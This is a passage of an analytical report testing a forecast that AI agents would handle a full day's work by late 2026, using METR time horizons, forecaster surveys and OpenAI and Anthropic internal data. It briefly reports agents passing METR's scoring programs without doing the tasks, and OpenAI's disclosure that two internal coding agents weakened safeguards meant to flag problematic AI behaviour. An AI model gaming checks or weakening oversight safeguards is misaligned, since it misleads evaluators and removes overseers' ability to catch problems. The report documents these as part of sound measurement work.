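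Seven weeks later, Cotra thought her forecast much too low. METR had by then put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. She suggested that the measure might stop making sense for such long tasks, because a month's work is easier to divide into separate parts than a day's work. Someone writing a simple browser game, for example, makes many small decisions that affect one another, so it is probably quickest for one person to do it all. An agent that could reliably handle a few weeks of work might therefore take on much larger projects by splitting them up, although Cotra thought this probably would not work completely.

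Cotra was confident that AI would complete long programming tasks, but her forecast for something like the whole-day reading was far more cautious. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. This is a more demanding test than automating one day of a researcher's work, so the chance of meeting the whole-day reading should be somewhat higher.

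Several months into 2026, other forecasters still doubted the reliable reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours and the public three.

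Survey respondents also estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more, which is almost the same test as the reliable reading of Dalrymple's forecast. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The median respondent in each group therefore expected the forecast, on that reading, to be at least a year too early.

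The panellists' year-end forecasts closely match the slower trend, though they may have reached them without extrapolating from it. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Doubling every seven months from there would give about 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. The forecasts already looked low on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, when METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

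The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the same panel, had predicted six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that something company leaders expected within six months would take between six and 18 months.

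Like most forecasters, Todd had underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He attributes this error partly to uncertainty over whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but progress continued at the faster rate.

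Todd's comparison covers only the questions that forecasters happened to ask, and many of those were about benchmarks, where progress had been unusually quick. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Even his relatively bullish forecast for the 80% horizon was six hours, two short of a full day, with eight hours near the top of his range. In October he thought six hours was still about right.

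## Checking it against task horizons measured during 2026

When the Guardian published Dalrymple's forecast, the best 50% horizon was less than one doubling short of a full day's work, which would meet the forecast if a 50% success rate counts. METR reported that doubling in February. By November, according to press accounts of METR's latest results, leading agents were completing tasks that take a person about a working week. It is much less clear whether agents meet the forecast if it requires them to be reliable, because that depends on how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer.

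### Past eight hours in February

METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its public list of horizons on 20 February, and on 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. On 5 March, Cotra gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the best horizon had doubled in a little over two months, faster than any trend METR had fitted.

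Cotra treated the estimate cautiously because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, less than a working day, to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the agents' attempts at random and measuring how much the horizon changes. On a typical success curve, an agent with a true horizon of 5.3 hours completes about 42% of day-long tasks, while one with a horizon of 66 hours completes about 85%. Opus 4.6 therefore probably met the benchmark reading of the forecast in February, but it may have fallen a little short.

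The next record reduced that doubt. On 8 May METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same day, METR added a warning to the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Where the old tasks ran out

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By the spring it had few such tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took about 30 hours.

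Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 of those tasks took exactly 16 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would solve about half of them, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon about 68%. But with so few tasks, luck in which ones METR included would typically move a score by about nine percentage points, so the two agents could easily get the same score.

The thousands of attempts, which include repeated runs of each task, provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the attempts by model and task and found that in 83% of the groups, the model always succeeded or always failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the groups. The tasks also come in 79 families of related problems, so a model that learns how to solve one may also solve others in its family.

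Cotra said in March that there were fewer long tasks than short ones, that METR had more often guessed how long the long ones take people, and that the whole set was "nearly saturated", so it was hardly useful for telling strong models apart. She also doubted that her colleagues could make enough new tasks of the same kind to keep measuring agents until the end of the year. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

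For the next few months METR had to judge new models without a reliable horizon. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, although it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR thought the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, which is much harder than automating a day of work.

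In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on a task based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. This is useful evidence that progress continued, but it cannot be converted into a task horizon in hours.

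The public record for these months is therefore incomplete. As of August, METR's list still had no horizon for several released models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, extends METR's trends to a working day, week, month and year. It works around the same limit by leaving out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This is a sensible way to avoid bad data, but it means the strongest models don't affect the projected dates.

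### METR's update of November 2026

METR published results from a new set of tasks, TH2, on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work that could speed up AI research. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also has more open-ended work, including judgement tasks on which the models did much worse. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check.

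*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so the first claim most likely refers to a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. If it referred to an 80% success rate, agents would easily have met Dalrymple's forecast even when it is read as requiring reliable performance.

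The two figures fit the earlier measurements well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in a little over six months, or around August. That doubling time amounts to a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already described that pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If The Information's figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by November. In January it had been unclear whether horizons were doubling every seven months or every four, and the 2026 figures clearly favoured the faster rate.

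A 40-hour horizon would also be at the upper end of Cotra's range in January, but far short of what she guessed in March.

The human times behind these results are uncertain. Where METR has no timings from paid testers, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Paid timings are more trustworthy but quickly become expensive as tasks get longer. Timing a 40-hour task once takes a week of a skilled person's time, and if people fail at such tasks as often as they failed at the longer tasks in METR's original set, each usable timing would take nearly two weeks of work. Even in the original set, METR relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks. The "working week" is therefore only a rough figure, and 30 or 60 hours would be just as believable.

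*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) shows a much higher reconstructed figure, with the best 80% horizon reaching 26.7 hours by 1 September. This figure comes from converting models' scores on the ECI, a general index of AI capability, into METR horizons, rather than from direct measurement. Naam disputes it because company data on real work show far shorter horizons. It is also hard to reconcile with press reports of METR's update, since an agent with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally have a 50% horizon of over 100 hours, more than two working weeks.

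### What a 40-hour horizon means for a day's work

The forecast concerns day-long tasks, so a 40-hour horizon has to be converted into a chance of success at eight hours. On METR's success curve, with a 50% horizon of H hours and a slope of b, that chance is

p(8 hours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(H / 8)))

GPT-5's results give a reasonable first guess for the slope, b. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's original results for that model as 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which makes b about 0.56. A 40-hour horizon is five times eight hours, and log₂ 5 is 2.32. Multiplying 2.32 by 0.56 gives 1.3, which the formula converts to about a 79% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

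That easily meets the benchmark reading and falls just short of the reliable one. Other slopes give different results, so the table holds the 50% horizon at 40 hours and varies only the ratio between the two horizons.

| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Where METR found this ratio | Slope b | Chance on an eight-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low end of the usual range in its original paper | 0.69 | 83% | 10 hours |
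| 5.5 | GPT-5 | 0.56 | 79% | 7.3 hours |
| 6 | High end of the usual range in its original paper | 0.54 | 78% | 6.7 hours |
| 10.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 72% | 3.7 hours |

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours passes the reliable reading if its 80% horizon is less than five times shorter, meaning more than 8 hours. The early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes was 5.2 times shorter than its 50% horizon of 16 hours. The 16 hours was a minimum, so the true ratio may have been higher.

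METR's data don't determine the slope very precisely, even for GPT-5, which it tested thoroughly. The 95% interval for that model's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. METR's January revision also raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes. If the 80% horizon had stayed at 25 minutes, the slope would fall to 0.45 and the chance of success on an eight-hour task to 74%. But the 80% horizon may well have risen too, so it is safer to take both horizons from the same set of tasks. For the same reason, if METR has measured a model's 80% horizon on the new tasks, that measurement should replace this whole calculation for that model.

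Ord's original model assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. It gives a more optimistic estimate, that an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete 87% of eight-hour tasks. Ord has abandoned that assumption, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) later reanalysed the individual attempts in both of METR's public datasets and, under its own modelling assumptions, found no evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task.

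This does not justify the 87% figure, however. Tasks vary in how well they suit an agent. Even if the risk of failure stayed constant within each task, a growing share of the agent's successes on longer tasks would come from those that suit it, so its overall success rate would fall more slowly than Ord's model predicts. A randomly chosen day-long task may or may not suit the agent, so the measured ratios in the table, which cover both kinds, are a better guide.

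### Objections to the measure

A common complaint is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Nathan Witkin argues this in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and also objects to people sharing the chart as though it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff. METR's own ratings support the complaint about the tasks. METR rates each task on sixteen factors that make work messy, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8.

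This objection is correct, but it barely affects the benchmark and reliable readings, which by definition concern self-contained tasks. It matters much more for delegated work. Other research also suggests that horizons are less informative outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that across a broad range of paid work, the time a task takes people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. METR found the same problem with tasks that involve understanding video. On METR's software tasks, however, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well.

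Errors in the human times are a more serious problem because they change the horizon directly. Nguyen and Fithian note that experts set the times for 29% of the old tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters by rerunning METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable:

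- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting the failed human attempts that METR leaves out raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

The second result supports Dalrymple's forecast, since it suggests that METR has been understating what agents can do. The third could count for or against the forecast. Dividing the reported 40 hours by 2.3 leaves about 17 hours, which still easily satisfies the benchmark reading. Assuming GPT-5's slope, an agent with that horizon would complete about 65% of day-long tasks. Multiplying by 2.3 instead gives 92 hours and a success rate of about 88%. An error of this size therefore cannot change the verdict on the benchmark reading, but it could put the success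 rate well above or below the 80% threshold for the reliable reading.

METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. If those people finished faster than an ordinary specialist would, the tasks would look too short and the measured horizons of the best agents would be too low. This bias might affect the growth rate as well.

Nguyen and Fithian object to METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Their estimates for older models with horizons in that range differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same curves. An eight-hour task lies in the part of the range where METR's assumption works well, so their correction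 barely affects this forecast.

Their warning about longer tasks affects it a little more. In October, six weeks before METR's update, they wrote that there was no reason to assume the relationship would continue beyond the existing tasks. Difficulty might level off again, for instance if a week-long project is mostly a day's hard thinking followed by four days of routine work. An agent could then go from a 20-hour to a 40-hour horizon without becoming much more capable, and the conversion above would exaggerate its success at eight hours.

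Gregory Lewis makes a broader criticism in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A jump from five hours to ten may be a larger or smaller improvement than a jump from 20 to 40. If Lewis is right, the 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on METR's scale and may be a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. But on these two readings, Dalrymple's forecast only requires agents to pass a fixed point, and whether they do so does not depend on the units being equal.

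The software around a model can also change its score. When METR moved to a new testing system in January, it ran the same tasks on both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR thinks that changes to the tasks and random noise explain most of its revisions. Still, a horizon measures a model together with its tools, so better tools might have raised some of the scores.

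METR's reviewers also have to decide what counts as success, because agents sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and people check the suspicious ones and change the scores where necessary. A missed case makes an agent look better than it is. Reviewers are probably more likely than average to miss one in a day-long task, because they have a longer record of the agent's work to read.

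### The month in which agents passed each test

If the forecast is read as a claim about benchmarks, agents most likely met it in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The May result for Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, although a horizon of exactly 16 hours would still fall to seven if METR's human times were too long by the full factor of 2.3. The horizon of a working week reported in November would exceed a working day even with that error. On this reading, Dalrymple was right with months to spare, and the trends known in January had pointed to the same result.

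The best starting point for the reliable reading is the early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.37 doublings. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached eight hours in early October. Any doubling time below about 5.7 months would meet the 31 December deadline, but at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would not reach eight hours until February 2027. Counting from the publication date slightly biases the result against the forecast, since the model already existed by then.

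The November results give a similar estimate. Dividing a 50% horizon of 40 hours by four to six, the ratio METR originally found between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives an 80% horizon of 6.7 to ten hours. Todd's forecast of six hours would fall just below that range.

The reliable reading is undecided, though more likely true than false. The calculation rests on a rounded press figure and on a slope that METR has never measured precisely, and a modest change in either would reverse the answer. The 80% horizon has also fallen behind the 50% horizon before, in late 2025.

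A direct count would be more convincing than any of these conversions. METR could take tasks that last about eight hours, preferably ones that people have completed under timed conditions, and report how often the best agents finish them. Nguyen and Fithian already draw such charts from the old data, with a separate line for each task length, including four and 16 hours. If an eight-hour line crossed 80% before the end of December, it would settle the question without requiring agreement on the length of a working week.

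## Checking it against work delegated inside AI companies

METR collects its own tasks, so even a perfect score on them would not show how often agents finish the work that researchers at AI companies give them. OpenAI has published the most direct evidence. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 35% of the assignments that would take a person four to eight hours. If Dalrymple's forecast is read as a claim about delegated work, it requires agents to complete more than half of the assignments that would take a person eight hours.

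The figure comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. AI researchers call the frontier of AI's abilities jagged because a model may manage one difficult job and then fail at another that looks easier. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which the company published earlier, on 6 September, explained how it counted a success.

### How OpenAI counts a success

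OpenAI analysed tasks that its researchers had already given its agents in the course of their work. For the September report, an AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its success chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks probably include a good deal of ordinary engineering.

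The great advantage of this method is that the tasks are real, but the outcomes of some are hard to judge. If an agent repairs a broken script, the record usually shows whether the script ran afterwards. If the agent explains why one model scores better than another, nobody may find out for weeks whether the explanation was right, and OpenAI would probably have had to leave that task out as uncertain. The success rates are therefore likely to be more reliable for work that people can check quickly than for other work. The human times are also less reliable than METR's, because they are all estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

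For the November report, OpenAI compared March with October using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for the two longest groups of tasks it covers.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | Completed without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
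| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not account for all of this improvement. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that people may have become better at choosing what to delegate. But in September OpenAI wrote that its researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each group were getting harder too, the table understates how much the agents improved.

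A full working day is at the upper edge of the four-to-eight-hour group, so that group's 35% success rate is probably too high for it. A success curve of the type METR uses gives a rough correction. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve through October's two rates reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and falls to about 30% at eight hours, up from about 10% in March. Such a curve fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the curve is wrong. But the eight-hour estimate would have to be about 20 percentage points too low for the true rate to reach 50%.

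### What counts as help

The October success rate counts only tasks that agents finished "without human intervention". In the September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have succeeded at over 70% of such tasks when people were allowed to step in, twice the unaided rate. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI had since changed its method and the agents had improved. Even so, a researcher who says that agents "usually" finish long assignments may be describing their own experience accurately, because they are including the times they helped.

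A researcher might intervene without rescuing the agent, by answering a sensible question from it or changing their mind about what they wanted. Under the rule that seemed fairest for this reading, a question from the agent doesn't count against it, but a later correction does. If assisted and unaided successes were equally common, about two in five of the assisted successes would have to involve only such harmless help to raise October's rate from 35% to 50%. That is possible for tasks of four to eight hours. At a full eight hours, where the unaided rate is nearer 30%, the share would have to be two in three, which is harder to believe.

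An AI agent can complete a task and still cause damage that the success rate doesn't measure. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A manager probably wouldn't count a job as a day's work done if a new employee had also weakened safeguards while finishing it.

### Which jobs agents finish

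Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

The first of these jobs involves monitoring a model as it trains, sometimes for days, and noticing when a machine crashes or the model's metrics stop improving. This is tedious for people but well suited to software, which can run without breaks. Inference and serving code has to handle requests from many users at once, quickly and on expensive chips, and it has to work with the company's existing systems.

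Redwood Research argues that agents do well on big software projects because they can test their work and keep fixing it. That doesn't fully account for this result, since the speed of serving code is fairly easy to measure. Agents may instead struggle because the work requires detailed knowledge of OpenAI's own systems. METR's contractors lacked this kind of knowledge about a project when they took much longer than its maintainers. The 25% jobs may also have been longer on average than the 79% ones.

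Because the success rates are so far apart, the overall average depends on what people choose to delegate. If monitoring made up 10% of assignments and agents succeeded at a quarter of everything else, they would complete 30% overall. If monitoring then grew to 30% of assignments, the average would rise to 41% without any improvement in the models. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

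The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work that somebody else has to clean up.

### Google's figures, and a gap with the benchmarks

Google has also published figures on its internal work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work "are getting automated" while people remain involved.

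The writer Ramez Naam compared the two companies' data with METR's benchmark, using the 80% horizon. He took Google's figures from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. For the models that the companies' own data covered, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. When he instead used the best model available on 1 September, with its reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

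The curve through OpenAI's two published rates for October gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, similar to the nine-minute figure. The horizon is this short, even for agents that can spend a night rebuilding large programs, because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Agents that complete a third of half-day jobs therefore still fail at many that take half an hour. The 16-minute figure matters to anyone who wants to delegate small chores without checking the results.

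For a forecast about a whole day's work, however, the 80% horizon makes the gap look larger than it needs to. The same curve has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. Press accounts of METR's November results put its benchmark horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, which is about 18 times as long. That gap is still huge, but much smaller than the factor of 133 from the 80% horizon.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because at 80% success OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he criticises would have predicted. The growth rate here also depends on the success rate chosen. Curves through OpenAI's March and October figures show the 80% horizon rising from about 13 minutes to 16. Over the same seven months, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. OpenAI's agents got much better at long assignments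 but remained nearly as likely as before to fail at a short one. METR's tasks showed a similar pattern in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% and made no progress at 80%.

### Why the two kinds of horizon differ

Part of the gap comes from whose time the hours refer to. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who knows the code, the estimate for the same job will be much lower. On a small set of real jobs, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to between 2.2 and 8 hours. Familiarity with the project could therefore just about explain the whole gap at a 50% success rate, but only at the extreme end of METR's range, so something else probably contributes.

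One likely candidate is the way people write requests. A benchmark task has to contain everything a stranger needs. A researcher at a company might just ask the agent to fix last night's evaluation because it looks wrong again, without mentioning which evaluation, what "wrong" means or that a colleague changed the data on Tuesday. A person at the next desk would already know some of this, but an agent may guess badly. Naam makes the related point that because benchmarks need mechanical grading, they favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work.

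Researchers' choices about what to delegate can also raise or lower the success rate. Some hand over jobs they know the agent can do, while others try it on whatever they are stuck on, because they lose little if it fails. The second habit would especially lower the 80% horizon. If people do the easy ten-minute jobs themselves and delegate only the annoying ones, agents will seem worse at ten-minute jobs than they are.

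METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR's tasks mostly have a fixed test and a pass mark, while OpenAI's classifier has to infer what the researcher wanted and whether they got it. It might count a working result as a failure because the user abandoned it when the plan changed, or count a subtly broken one as a success because the user accepted it.

One of the three criticisms Naam addresses in his article is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for reconstructing METR horizons. This criticism has some merit, since moving from the matched models to the best model roughly quadruples his ratios, and a comparison with METR's direct measurements would be simpler. But it hardly affects the delegated-work reading, which relies mainly on OpenAI's own numbers.

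Another criticism is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. The data might not exist, or the bug might be in somebody else's hardware. If 15% of OpenAI's assignments were impossible for anyone, excluding them would raise October's success rates from 46% and 35% to 54% and 41%, and double the 80% horizon to a little over half an hour. This objection therefore weakens Naam's ratios considerably, but it helps Dalrymple's forecast much less. Agents would have completed half of the possible eight-hour assignments only if about 40% of all eight-hour assignments were impossible. METR's human testers failed at many of the longer tasks, so it would help to know how often OpenAI's own staff fail when they do the kinds of jobs they delegate.

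The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because, he complains, the company has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam has shown that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job a company can hand to an agent. His claim that the difference proves the benchmark charts wrong is less convincing, because METR's tasks and OpenAI's assignments differ in so many ways that both sets of numbers could be accurate. Redwood Research had also expected a gap, but its estimate of a factor of two or three now looks far too small.

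### Running time and spending

OpenAI's most widely repeated figures measure how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. The Rundown AI reports that by October agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day and the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400.

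OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they produced, but Fortune (2026) described the August figure as "three days of research output" for each day that people worked. An agent that watches a training run for 12 hours overnight adds a day and a half to the total, although a person might have spent only a few minutes checking it. If four agents work on the same bug, all of their running time counts, even if the researcher discards three of the answers.

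Running time can also make agents look less productive than they are. An agent that completes a day-long task in half an hour adds only a sixteenth of a workday to the total. So 5.7 workdays of running time could represent far more than 5.7 days of human work, or almost none. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents but can't show how many researchers they could replace.

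Spending has the same problem. OpenAI said the increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much and gives it the same jobs, spending doubles. The dollar values are also list prices, which OpenAI does not pay for its own computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day", but that was the 90th percentile in October, so a tenth of them used more.

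OpenAI's researchers were also contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But the company's computing power had grown too, which may explain some of the increase in experiments, and the number of experiments doesn't measure whether they were worth running.

There is better evidence of agents taking over technical support from people. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents seem to have replaced human effort here, since researchers still needed help but asked colleagues for it less often. However,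 most of these questions probably took much less than a day's work to answer.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. Taken literally, this means that 60% of the team with agents would be at least as useful as the whole team without them. But the question was hypothetical, and even an accurate answer would reflect the agents' total value, including small jobs and assisted work, so it would not show that an agent could finish a day-long assignment alone.

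### The research intern due in September

OpenAI had a public target similar to Dalrymple's forecast. eWeek reports that in October 2025, about two months before the Guardian interview appeared, chief executive Sam Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant as capable as a research intern, and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher.

OpenAI's September report says that "according to our measurements" the company had reached its goal of building a research intern on schedule. The report defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

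A few days is longer than the single day in Dalrymple's forecast, but the definition is much looser than the delegated-work reading. "Can" sets no success rate, just as "able" doesn't in the Guardian's wording, so an agent that finished one three-day task in five would arguably qualify. "Under human direction" allows a supervisor to step in as often as necessary. The report that announced the intern's arrival also said that agents still needed significant human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

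OpenAI also set the target, chose the measurements and judged the result, and it had an interest in meeting a deadline its chief executive had announced. It deserves some credit for then publishing figures that make the achievement look more modest. An outsider who saw only the November success rates would be unlikely to guess that the company had declared ten weeks earlier that its agents could do jobs lasting several days.

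The two statements can both be true. An agent may complete some three-day tasks, particularly those with clear instructions and a good way to check the result, yet fail at most of the half-day tasks that a busy researcher describes in two lines. The intern target is closest to the benchmark reading of Dalrymple's forecast, but it applies to real work done under supervision.

### Whether agents usually finish a day's assignment

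Anthropic's figures are the best reason to doubt that OpenAI's results represent the whole industry. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and fixed a broken pipeline, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. To calculate the share, Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

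On this reading, that engineer has delegated the job, since approving a finished repair doesn't count as a rescue. But the 26% is a share of all the company's work and can't be converted into a success rate. Claude might have led a quarter of the work by completing nearly everything people gave it, or by completing half of a much larger amount. A person may also have done the hardest part of a task that Claude finished "most of". Anthropic may well be ahead of OpenAI, but its figures don't show that Claude usually completes day-long assignments alone.

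Agents at OpenAI had clearly not reached that point in October. To reach it by 31 December, their success rate on eight-hour assignments would have to rise from about 30% to 50% in roughly two and a half months, after taking seven months to rise from about 10% to 30%. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate as between March and October, agents will complete half of such assignments in late February 2027. If the 50% horizon instead keeps doubling every five months, they will do so in July. One of the extrapolations from January's trends also pointed to mid-2027.

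The forecast is therefore provisionally wrong on the delegated-work reading. Dalrymple was probably two to seven months too early, a small error for a forecast made a year ahead. OpenAI's newest models could still beat the trend, and the company may not publish its December figures until well into 2027. The forecast has probably already come true for some jobs. A researcher can hand most of the work of watching training runs to an agent, but a colleague who delegates serving code should expect three out of four assignments to come back unfinished or wrong.

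## Checking it against research that calls for judgement

The assignments OpenAI counted, like METR's tasks, begin after a researcher has decided what is worth doing. On the whole-day reading, AI must also make that decision and judge the results. METR, Epoch AI and a Princeton-led team tested these abilities in 2026. Their tests are few and vary widely in length, but the models fell short in all of them, often in similar ways.

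### Why judgement is harder to train than coding

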